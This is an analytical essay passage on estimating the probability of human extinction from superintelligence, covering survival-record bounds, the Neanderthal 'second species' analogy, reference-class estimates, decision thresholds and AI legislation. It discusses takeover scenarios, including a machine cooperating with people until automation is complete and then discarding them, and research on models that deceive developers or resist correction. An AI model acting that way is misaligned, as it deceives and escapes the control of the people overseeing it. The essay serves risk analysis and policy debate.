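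The last row is less reliable, because a genus can survive while most of its species die out. But data on extinct hominins lead to a similar estimate. Half of them lasted longer than about 620,000 years in the fossil record, which would correspond to a yearly extinction risk of roughly 1 in 900,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their limits with the frequency of large asteroid impacts, exploding stars and mass extinctions, and found no conflict.

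As in the argument about colliders, only survivors can examine the record, so it could be misleading. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters by modeling how long a species takes to produce scientists. If natural risks were very high, the few species that produced scientists would mostly have done so early and would see a short record, so a long record is still evidence against very high risks. If science depends on a single chance development, correcting for this bias less than doubles the highest risk that the record allows. The argument fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to appear, but they think this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe.

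The limits apply only to hazards that existed throughout the record and have not become worse. For a newer hazard, t is the time since it appeared. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, which by the 10% standard only rules out a yearly extinction risk from them of more than about 2.8%. Nobody has yet lived with a superintelligence, so t is zero. The chance of surviving zero years is 1 however large μ is, so the record sets no limit on the risk from superintelligence.

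The Neanderthals could have found the same reassurance in their past, since by 45,000 years ago they had survived for about 385,000 years. By the 10% standard, that record implied a yearly extinction risk below 1 in 167,000, and a risk of no more than 3% over the next 5,000 years. They were extinct by the end of those 5,000 years. This could have been bad luck, but if modern humans were the main cause, the calculation failed because that danger had been absent for nearly all of the Neanderthals' history.

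## How far the extinct human species are a guide to superintelligence

People who warn about superintelligence often compare our future with the past of species that humans displaced. Applied to the extinct humans, the argument runs:

1. A more capable species, *Homo sapiens*, spread into places where other humans lived.
2. The less capable humans disappeared, without anyone needing to hate them or plan their extinction.
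3. A superintelligence would stand to us as *Homo sapiens* stood to them.
4. So our own extinction is a live possibility.

A "live possibility" could be anything from a probability just above zero to a serious danger.

### From gorillas to Neanderthals

In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains the reasoning in *If We Succeed* (2022). Our intelligence gives us power over other species, so if we build machines far more intelligent than we are, we will have to keep power over them forever. Russell called this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

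*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) quotes a preview of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that also uses gorillas as an example. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the whole range of human thinking.) Bostrom wrote that other animals have stronger muscles but we have cleverer brains, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on us than on them. Our fate would depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way.

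Gorillas have lost control of their future but are still alive, so they illustrate a loss of control much better than they illustrate extinction.

In *Which AI Risks Matter?*, Campanella (2024) calls the emergence of an intelligence that could marginalize humanity "as plausible as human evolution itself". By his account, our lineage split from the gorillas' some ten million years ago, and only by luck. Human evolution proves that a species can end up beside a far cleverer relative, but not that anyone can build a far cleverer intelligence out of computer chips.

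The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the argument its usual name in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AI could become better than people at the tasks by which we keep control of the world, he wrote, which might leave humanity as only the second most powerful "species" on earth. He called this the second species argument. Ngo then spelled out what it requires:

- people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves;
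- those systems will pursue large-scale, long-term goals, because many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals;
- those goals will by default conflict with what we want, because our wishes are complex and our tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

None of Ngo's premises is about gorillas or Neanderthals, so his argument is no weaker if the comparison with other species is a poor one. He still has to defend each premise even if the comparison is sound.

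In the introduction to the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduces the argument to two claims, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes the intuition, and adds that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person* (2023), compares us with wild animals that live near people. People can decide on a whim to build a parking lot where the animals live, and the animals will never know why. The builders have nothing against the animals, so the argument doesn't assume that the machine would hate us.

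In 2015, Bostrom asked why neither chimpanzees nor Neanderthals had "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they certainly had reasons to. He answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this than we are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes the remark on its page *Second species argument for AI x-risk*.

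The evidence that *Homo sapiens* contributed to the extinction of another human species is fairly good only for the Neanderthals. The boldest version of the argument from such extinctions is a reader's comment on *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a forum post by kpurens. The reader claims that we have driven every rival of our kind extinct in the seven million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, so if AI becomes able to compete with us ecologically, we will probably die out like *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* or *Homo habilis*. But all three died out long before *Homo sapiens* appeared.

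### Whether intelligence made the difference

Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and they may have been no less intelligent. Pinheiro (2026), in *We Are the Neanderthals*, presents us as the next kind of human to be replaced, but he also says that Neanderthals controlled fire, made sophisticated tools, hunted formidable animals and cared for injured companions. In 2020, specialists rated possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance and gave one of the lowest scores to cognitive advantages of modern humans.

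If Neanderthals were about as intelligent as modern humans, their extinction is not an example of greater intelligence prevailing. Someone could keep the argument by replacing "intelligent" with the vaguer word "capable", which covers anything that helped modern humans spread, such as larger social networks or more births. But if "more capable" only means "the one that survived", the premise is true by definition and can't be used to predict a new case. Ngo's wording is better because he says in advance that the abilities that matter are the ones people use to keep control of the world.

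A small difference in ability would make the Neanderthals' fate more alarming in one respect. If rivals who were only slightly more capable helped to end a species that had lasted nearly 400,000 years, then a species can die out without being far less capable than its rivals.

There were never many Neanderthals, though. According to the podcast The Climate Chronicles (2025), every hominin species except ours seems to have had a tiny population, smaller than those of many other big predators. Today's human population is more than 50,000 times the highest estimate for Neanderthals. Inbreeding, a shortage of partners or a run of early deaths would not threaten a population of eight billion.

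A large population gives less protection against a steady decline. A population of 50,000 that shrank by 0.2% a year would die out in about 5,400 years. At the same rate, a population of eight billion would last about 11,400 years, only about twice as long despite being 160,000 times as large. People today count births and deaths, so they would notice the decline and try to reverse it, but they might not succeed if something else controlled their food, land or energy.

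### Species that live beside smarter ones

Most animals live alongside more intelligent animals without being harmed by that intelligence. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. Freitas-Groff quotes a similar remark from an earlier report by Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. This counts against the inference some people draw from our power over chimpanzees, that greater intelligence brings power.

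A defender of the analogy can answer that intelligence may bring control only above some threshold, which people have crossed and chimpanzees have not. A superintelligence would be above it by definition. Such a threshold is plausible, since farming, weapons and cities all seem to need abilities that chimpanzees lack. But we know of only one species above it, so the analogy would then rest on a single case instead of a pattern across many species.

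Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the fullest critique of the analogy in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They argue that superior intelligence does not decide extinctions. In the late Devonian period, plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped kill three-quarters of all species. Many of those species were presumably more intelligent than plants. Freitas-Groff mentions two similar cases, in which bacteria may have frozen the planet and burrowing worms may have wiped out much of the earliest animal life.

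These examples count against the idea that smarter species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones, but they are otherwise little comfort. Plants, which have no intentions, killed organisms more intelligent than themselves. An industry that altered the air or the climate to suit its operations could be just as deadly to people, whether or not the machines running it were intelligent.

The pattern of which animals died out after humans arrived may be a better guide to superintelligence than how intelligent those animals were. According to kpurens, the losses were concentrated among large mammals that would have competed with people directly or indirectly. The losses were far lighter in Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, than on continents that humans reached suddenly. Dogs did well by forming a partnership with humans.

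The post takes the African animals as a sign that people could adapt to AI if the two develop together. Animals adapted to human hunters over many generations, but AI has changed greatly within one human generation, so our bodies and instincts will not adapt in time. Laws and habits can change faster. Dogs are a less encouraging precedent than they seem, because people decide which dogs may breed. Humans under similar control would have avoided extinction but still suffered an existential catastrophe.

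### Whether machines would stand to us as we stood to them

Pinker objects to ranking animals, people and machines on one scale of intelligence. Alexander replies with research on animals. Rats' scores on different mental tests are correlated, as people's are, and comparisons between species of primates and birds suggest a similar general ability. The AI systems that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

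Russell's position is somewhere between theirs. He thinks a single scale of intelligence is too simple, because a search engine has an excellent memory but no ability to plan, and a chess program is the reverse. But he expects that by the time AI is as general as human thinking, it will almost certainly be far ahead of us in many areas. That seems right, and it makes the comparison with Neanderthals less exact. Neanderthals and modern humans had similar minds, whereas a machine might be vastly better than people at most things and still have odd weaknesses that people could exploit.

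AI Impacts also lists the objection that humans dominate because they can communicate and store what they learn in books and tools, not because of their individual brains. If so, a machine with a better brain would not automatically have what made us powerful. However, Russell expects every general-purpose AI to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race, and Richards and colleagues themselves point out that digital copying is nearly instantaneous. So if our power comes from culture, machines could acquire that culture faster than any child does.

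Some optimists expect peace between people and machines for reasons unrelated to intelligence. They argue that violence is wasteful and risky, that trade is usually more beneficial, and that AI systems would be numerous and might oppose one another. The same was true of modern humans, who could have traded with Neanderthals and probably fought among themselves, yet the Neanderthals disappeared. Their extinction shows that these conditions do not guarantee survival, but it is weak evidence that such conditions generally fail to prevent extinction, since nobody knows whether violence played much part.

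### Food, land and electricity

Two groups of hunters in one valley need the same game, whereas a machine does not eat and currently gets everything it uses from people. Richards and colleagues say that one species causes another's extinction by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment. They argue that current AI does none of these. It cannot physically hunt us, its carbon emissions are small compared with those of transport and construction, and people decide how many data centres to build.

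That is a fair description of AI in 2023, but a superintelligence might need far more resources. Power plants and factories take up land, as farming does. In the passage from "AI 2027" that Pinker quotes, the machines spend about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. They build around people at first, and kill them only when they find them too much of an impediment.

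Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most such scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paperclip-making machine that consumes our bodies as raw materials. Bodies are a poor source of metal, but a machine that had no use for them could still take people's farmland. If machine-run industry occupied 1% of the world's land and doubled in area every five years, it would cover all of it in about 33 years. This assumes that the machines keep expanding, and a machine with modest aims would stop much earlier.

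Richards and colleagues also argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve us because it could not maintain itself without us. They compare this to our need for plants that produce oxygen. Such dependence would be a strong protection while it lasted, but only for as many people as the machine needed.

They accept that a superintelligence might decide people were superfluous if machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making and construction. But they think such an economy would take a long time to build, because robotics advances much more slowly than software, and that each major step gives people a chance to intervene.

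But companies have a strong financial incentive to take those steps. Russell estimates that using general-purpose AI and robots to give everyone a respectable standard of living would be worth about $13.5 quadrillion. Robots that could build the bridges and run the factories would also make human workers unnecessary. A machine that understood its dependence on people might also cooperate until the automation was complete, so its cooperation before then would not prove that it intended to continue.

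Another large difference is that people design and train AI, whereas gorillas did not design us and Neanderthals had no say in what modern humans wanted. If developers can give a superintelligence goals that include our survival, the extinction of a rival species is a poor guide to what would happen to us.

The central dispute about alignment is whether people can make a superintelligence act in their interests. Russell thinks the usual method of giving a machine a fixed objective would almost inevitably go wrong, because nobody can state everything people want completely and correctly. He compares it to getting three wishes from a genie and using the last to undo the first two. He proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore defer to them. He uses the gorilla problem to argue for this change in design and does not treat our fate as settled.

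Hoel uses an example he heard from Yudkowsky to illustrate how training can produce unintended goals. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet most of what people do has little to do with that, and men are generally not eager to donate to sperm banks. The example shows that training can go wrong in this way, but not how often it will, because developers can inspect and correct their systems far more deliberately than evolution could.

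### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff tried to quantify the analogy by looking for reference classes that the arrival of a superhuman AI might belong to and measuring how often each led to something like extinction. He calls this a rough, non-academic exercise and offers the figures as starting points to adjust in light of other arguments.

He began estimating the risk from a more intelligent species by looking at large animals, about half of whose species died out after humans spread around the world, between about 38,000 and 2,000 BCE. On that basis alone, a species that meets a much more intelligent newcomer has a 50% chance of extinction.

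But humans are not the only intelligent animals. There are eight living species of great ape, including ours, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven have never caused an extinction. The average loss per great ape species is therefore

(50% + 7 × 0%) / 8 = 6.25%

There are about 450 species of primate. If all of them count as intelligent newcomers, the average is

(50% + 449 × 0%) / 450 = 0.11%

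He repeated the calculation for other groups of victims and for genera, which are groups of related species that share the first part of their scientific name, such as *Homo*. There are four living genera of great apes and 72 of primates.

| Victims | Loss after humans arrived | Average per great ape | Average per primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genera of large animals | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Species of large animals | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
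| Species of large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species (projected for the next 100 years) | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The highest figure in the table is about 1,900 times the lowest, and all the figures come from the effects of a single species. It is also unclear whether species or genera are the right unit for humans. *Homo sapiens* is the only living member of its genus, so our extinction would end both the species and the genus.

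Dividing by eight makes sense for someone who has no idea whether a superintelligence would affect its neighbors as people do or as orangutans do. Someone who is sure it would resemble people should use 50%, and someone who thinks there is an even chance of that should use 25%. The choice of reference class therefore depends on how similar one thinks a superintelligence would be to us, which is what the original disagreement was about.

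The large animals also took tens of thousands of years to disappear, but Freitas-Groff wanted to estimate the risk of human extinction within fifty years. If a superintelligence changed the world no faster than a biological species does, almost nothing would happen in that time. If its speed depended on how much it computed, it might do in fifty years everything that people have done. He gave the two assumptions equal weight.

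Other reference classes lead to quite different results. These are his estimates for the first fifty years after the arrival of superhuman AI:

| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and pandemics | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
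| Harm from existing AI systems | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |

Starting from the effects of more intelligent species gives an average estimate of extinction risk about 1,200 times higher than starting from asteroids and pandemics. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species. He thinks the figures for known threats are probably too low for AI, because a machine with goals might look for survivors, unlike an asteroid. He is unsure whether the figures for species are too high, because people get to design AI, or too low, because a superintelligence might improve itself and move further ahead of people than people ever did of other species.

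No invention has caused human extinction, so the figures for inventions use a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary extinction to the record. After n seemingly threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance that the next one is fatal is 0.5/(n + 1). That is 4.5% if ten earlier inventions seemed threatening, and 0.5% if a hundred did. The estimate depends on how many inventions one considers threatening, which is subjective.

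The estimate also depends on how the figures are averaged. The 6.7% for species is an ordinary weighted average, which the largest figures dominate. A geometric average, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, gives 0.52%. A single zero would make the geometric average zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next lowest figure. He had some zeros partly because introduced plant-eating mammals had not raised the extinction rate of island birds.

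His overall estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4% depending on the method. He estimates from the same exercise that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people, with averages of 16 to 26%. He concludes that AI is likely to gain a great deal of control over the world but unlikely to kill everyone, which matches what happened to the gorillas.

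Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer with a class that favors it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. LeCun's upper limit of one in ten thousand is at the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range, and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is near the top, even though it covers only ten years.

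The extinct humans are no more stable as a reference class. All six other kinds of human that lived within the last 300,000 years are extinct, a loss of 100%. If we count only the Neanderthals' extinction, to which there is fair evidence that our species contributed, the loss is one in six, or 17%. Including the seven other living great apes, which are also our relatives, lowers these figures to 46% and 8%.

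### Once or often

Neanderthals are a useful counterexample to the claim that humans are too adaptable and too widely spread for any human species to die out because of a more capable newcomer. They survived several ice ages and lived from Portugal to Siberia. The example works even for someone who doubts that modern humans were responsible for their extinction. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that modern humans were a main cause, she can be at most 50% sure that no human species ever dies out this way, which is far from the certainty that a probability of zero requires.

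The counterexample does not refute every reason for assigning a probability of zero. A sceptic who thinks that nobody can build a superintelligence, or that a machine could never act against its makers, can accept everything archaeologists believe about the Neanderthals without changing their mind.

It is much harder to use the extinct humans to estimate how often a less capable species dies out after meeting a more capable one. The worried forecasters in the 2023 study relied on such an estimate when they said more intelligent species had often been fatal to others. That is true of humans and the large animals they met, but not of chimpanzees and mice. Anyone who uses the Neanderthals to reach a figure such as 10% has to decide which past meetings resemble ours with a superintelligence, and most of the evidence for deciding that is about how people build AI and what goals it would have.

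A person can decline to assign probability zero without settling how far the extinct human species are a guide to superintelligence. Richards and colleagues reject nearly every step of the analogy and think extinction by a superintelligent AI is very unlikely, but they write that it is "not an impossibility".

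## What follows for action from a probability above zero

Almost anything a person does has some chance of ending in disaster, so knowing only that extinction by superintelligence has a probability above zero is not enough to decide what to do about it. That decision depends on how large the probability is, how much an action would lower it, and what else the same effort could achieve.

### Expected lives

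The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. Gowers uses the idea to explain why Tsimerman wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the sum is

0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

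The 0.1% is a tenth of a percentage point, as in a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If mathematicians instead removed one thousandth of a 10% risk, they would save 820,000 lives in expectation. Nobody can take a tenth of a percentage point off a risk that is smaller than that. For someone who accepts LeCun's ceiling of one in ten thousand, eliminating the risk would save at most 820,000 expected lives, and for someone who says one in a billion, it would save about eight.

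The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the most effective charities save a life for roughly $5,000. By that standard, reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $41 billion, and even a reduction of one in a million is worth $41 million.

The weak point in this argument is that nobody can measure whether a theorem has lowered the risk by one in a thousand, one in a billion or not at all. A theorem might raise the risk if it helped companies build more powerful systems sooner. Gowers presents the reduction only as an "if", and he reports that Tsimerman expects an international treaty slowing AI development to reduce the risk far more, especially in the short term.

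### Pascal's mugging

An expected-value calculation can favor acting on almost any probability if the stakes are high enough. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote a dialogue about it in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a magical reward.

Suppose a stranger offers to save a quadrillion people on distant worlds for £10, and you think there is a one in a trillion chance that he can and will. The expected result is 1,000 lives saved for £10, far better than any charity can manage. If you reply that your probability is really one in a quintillion, he can multiply his promise by a million. Bigger promises are surely less believable, but your probability would have to fall at least as fast as his promises grow to stop the expected result from growing too.

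Zero is the only probability that the stranger can't offset by claiming higher stakes. This may be part of why zero appeals to people who are tired of hearing about extinction. But someone who chooses zero for that reason is letting a problem about decisions determine what she believes.

Gowers's calculation is not much like a mugging, because Tsimerman didn't make up the number of people alive and can't raise it when somebody doubts him. It becomes more like one when people count future generations. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, so that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million of them. By that estimate, a project with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction saves 10,000 lives in expectation, and almost anyone can claim that their project has such a chance.

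### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold when making decisions. In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000. By the mortality tables of his day, this was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next 24 hours, a risk that such men do not worry about.

Two philosophers have revived the idea that sufficiently small probabilities can be ignored. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that making a decision is a practical activity, like machining a part, and that no practical activity requires infinite precision. He concluded that for each decision, a rational person may ignore probabilities below some threshold, which may differ between decisions. Bradley Monton wrote in 2019 that people may reasonably choose different thresholds, and put his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

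The table compares published estimates of extinction by AI with Buffon's threshold and Monton's.

| Estimate | Probability | Relative to Buffon's 1 in 10,000 | Relative to Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, within a decade | above 10% | over 1,000 times | over 200 trillion times |
| Superforecasters' median in 2022, by 2100 | 0.38% | 38 times | 7.6 trillion times |
| LeCun, no period | below 0.01% | below it | up to 200 billion times |
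| Superforecasters' median in 2022, by 2030 | 1 in a million | a hundredth | 2 billion times |
| Lowest answer above zero in 2022, by 2100 | about 1 in 100 billion | a ten-millionth | 20,000 times |

Nobody in the table may ignore the risk by Monton's standard, but LeCun may by Buffon's, and so may a typical superforecaster planning only as far as 2030. Whether someone may ignore the risk therefore depends mostly on the threshold, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Any threshold also treats nearly equal risks very differently. Under Buffon's, a risk of 1 in 9,999 to everyone alive counts as 820,000 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 10,001 counts as none.

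A worse problem is that people can get a risk under a threshold by dividing it into pieces. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over 74 years, is about 1 in 19,500 a year. Someone who applied Buffon's rule to each year separately would ignore the entire risk. Dividing the risk among companies, or among the ways in which people might die, has the same effect. In Buffon's own example, a man who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day has a 3.6% chance of dying within the year, which is high enough to justify making a will.

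The obvious fix is to add the probabilities of the separate risks and compare the total with the threshold, but this requires deciding which risks to include. If they include every risk a person will ever face, the total is never small enough to ignore.

It is also unclear whether the threshold should apply to the danger or to the difference one person can make to it. If a mathematician lowers a 10% risk by one in a million, the reduction is far below Buffon's threshold, although the risk itself is far above it. The chance that one vote decides a large election is usually below the threshold too, but if everyone dismissed their vote for that reason, nobody would vote. For shared dangers, it seems better to apply any threshold to the danger itself.

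### Dangers on both sides

In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal could have told the mugger that handing over the wallet might also, with some tiny probability, cause a catastrophe. Stopping AI also has a nonzero chance of leading to extinction. A ban might lead to war between nuclear powers, or leave people without a medicine they need in a pandemic. If any probability of extinction above zero were a sufficient reason to avoid an action, people would have to avoid both building superintelligence and refusing to build it.

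The objection defeats arguments that rely on "above zero" alone. It doesn't show that the dangers are equal, and some rough figures exist for comparing them. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) suggest that advanced AI might lower other extinction risks by designing vaccines, enforcing nuclear disarmament or helping people settle other planets, but might also raise them by designing germs or making nuclear escalation easier.

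The fossil record suggests that natural hazards have less than about a 0.12% chance of causing human extinction in any century. An AI that eliminated all these hazards would need more than 800 years to offset a 1% chance of killing everyone when it arrived. Human-made dangers are probably greater. Growiec and Prettner think nuclear and biological weapons might shorten humanity's expected lifespan to a tenth or a hundredth of what nature alone would allow. If the expected lifespan were 10,000 years, the risk of extinction would be about 1% a century, and an AI that removed that risk would offset its own 1% risk within a century.

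Most proposals are for delay, however, which sacrifices much less than giving up AI forever. If the risk of extinction from other causes is 1% a century, waiting twenty years adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk from those causes. If twenty years of research would cut the risk from AI by more than that, waiting makes extinction less likely overall.

The case for haste is stronger for someone who counts only the lives of people now alive. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would halve that number, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, the same expected loss as a 0.37% chance of extinction. Someone who gave no weight to future generations and was optimistic enough about medicine could therefore accept a real risk of extinction to get superintelligence sooner.

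### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, ask what risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version of their model, AI takes over the world and either kills everyone at once, with probability p, or looks after people well and makes the economy grow by 30% a year. Without a takeover, growth stays at 1.75%. Let W₀ be the total well-being of humanity without a takeover and W₁ the total in the good outcome, both discounted by 3% a year. The planner should accept the gamble if

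(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀

so the highest risk she will accept is 1 − W₀/W₁.

The answer depends on how much extra wealth benefits people who are already rich. Economists describe this with a number, θ. When θ is above 1, there is a limit to how much well-being wealth can bring.

| θ | Effect of ever greater wealth | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Well-being rises without limit, fairly fast | anything short of certainty |
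| 1 | Well-being rises without limit, slowly | 45% |
| 1.5 | Well-being approaches a ceiling | 0.28% |
| 2 | Well-being approaches a ceiling sooner | about 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5 because most studies of how people behave put it above 1. At that value, even the superforecasters' 0.38% would be too high to accept if it were the risk of extinction after a takeover.

But the 0.28% also rests on an assumption about how much people today consume relative to the level at which living is no better than being dead. The model's results imply that they consume about 47,000 times that level. At θ = 1.5, this already puts them within half a percent of the ceiling, so the planner will risk almost nothing for more. If people today consumed only 30 times that level, which seems at least as reasonable, the same formula would give a highest acceptable risk of about 11%.

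The discount rate also matters. With θ at 1.5, the planner would accept the *certain* extinction of humanity if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At 3% a year, everything after 196 years makes up only 0.28% of the total, so she gives up no more than she would by accepting the immediate gamble. Anyone who thinks that people born in the 23rd century matter as much as people alive today will find this hard to accept.

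Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Their claim that she would give up at least 10% even on LeCun's estimate is misleading, because the calculation assumes a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance fifty years later, once AI has taken over. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, the probability of doom is tiny mainly because a takeover hardly ever happens.

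The model is more useful for showing what people disagree about. Two people who both put the risk at 1% could reach opposite decisions because one thinks a much richer world would be much better and the other does not.

### Present harms

Many critics of extinction warnings object to the attention they receive. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the complaint as an argument. Its main premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

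- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it helps companies to steer public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws about AI systems that do not exist yet.

If so, the argument goes, such talk distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as spreading misinformation, invading privacy and treating some groups unfairly.

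Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of the four. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the worry too. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, dominated debates by playing down the dangers of their products. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Attention is also not fixed, since searches for AI ethics and money for organizations that work on it held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible, because work on one kind of harm may do nothing for another.

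Their case is mostly convincing, with two reservations. First, Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Second, the evidence about politicians is dated, since Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025. But he also signed one on companion chatbots that autumn, so interest in catastrophic risk had not displaced the older interest in more immediate harms.

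A better version of the complaint concerns priorities. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that other risks from AI are as important and much more urgent. They argued that a person using AI could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner. They added that if the signatories thought the danger was close, the executives among them should have shut down their data centers at once.

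That was a fair challenge to the executives. But a problem's urgency depends on both when the danger arrives and how long the solution takes. If superintelligence is fifteen years away and learning to control it takes twenty, people are already late. Lazar and colleagues also assumed that runaway AI would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, which was easier to believe in May 2023 than it is now.

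Both versions are about how to spend time and money, and neither gives a reason to lower the probability of extinction, let alone set it to zero.

### Caution under uncertainty

The philosopher Richard Chappell makes an "ultra-minimal" argument that high-stakes uncertainty warrants caution. It avoids Pascal's mugging because it starts from a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years rather than from any probability above zero. Even if superintelligence had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the overall risk would be 0.05%, five times Buffon's threshold. Chappell concludes that the danger calls for urgent investigation and for investment in precautions.

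A critic can reasonably reject the 1% because such a machine is unlikely to appear in any given five years and today's methods may not lead to one. But going far below 1% takes a good deal of confidence when several of the world's richest companies are trying to build one.

A critic can also accept the 1% but deny that more work would help. Companies, universities and governments already study the danger, so another researcher may add little. It may also be impossible to do useful research on a machine that nobody knows how to build. This second objection was stronger when AI systems could do less. Researchers can now test whether existing systems deceive their developers or resist correction, although the results may not carry over to a superintelligence.

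Chappell's conclusion is modest enough that most of this does not undermine it. Research costs little compared with what companies spend building AI, and people can stop funding it if they learn the danger is remote. A ban on superintelligence would cost far more if the danger turned out to be remote, and his premises do not justify one.

### Who has to show what before release

Lawmakers have to decide what happens while nobody knows how dangerous a system is. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any risk of catastrophe from 0.01% to 5%, and a society is willing to accept 0.1%. If the government must show that the risk is too high before it can intervene, it will fail, and the company can go ahead. On the same evidence, a company required to show that the risk is low enough will also fail, and the system will stay switched off.

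American law already uses both rules. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first show the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective. A company that sells a vitamin pill usually needs no approval, and the agency must show that the pill is unsafe before taking it off the market.

The state laws on advanced AI are closer to the rule for vitamins. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowing employees. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, it also requires published frameworks, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. Under both laws, a developer that publishes its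 framework, follows it and reports incidents can release a new model without anyone's permission.

Proposals in Congress have moved towards stricter rules for AI. In July 2026, two Republican House members proposed the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as a system of audits, incident reports and risk assessments. By September, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A power to block stops an unsafe model only if the government notices the danger and acts on it.

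The MONITOR Act, which is not yet law, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as the newsletter Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he had complained that Congress had left technology companies to regulate themselves, and had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside them.

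A statement published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The ban would cover building superintelligence as well as releasing it, and anyone who wants to build it would have to persuade scientists in general instead of a single agency.

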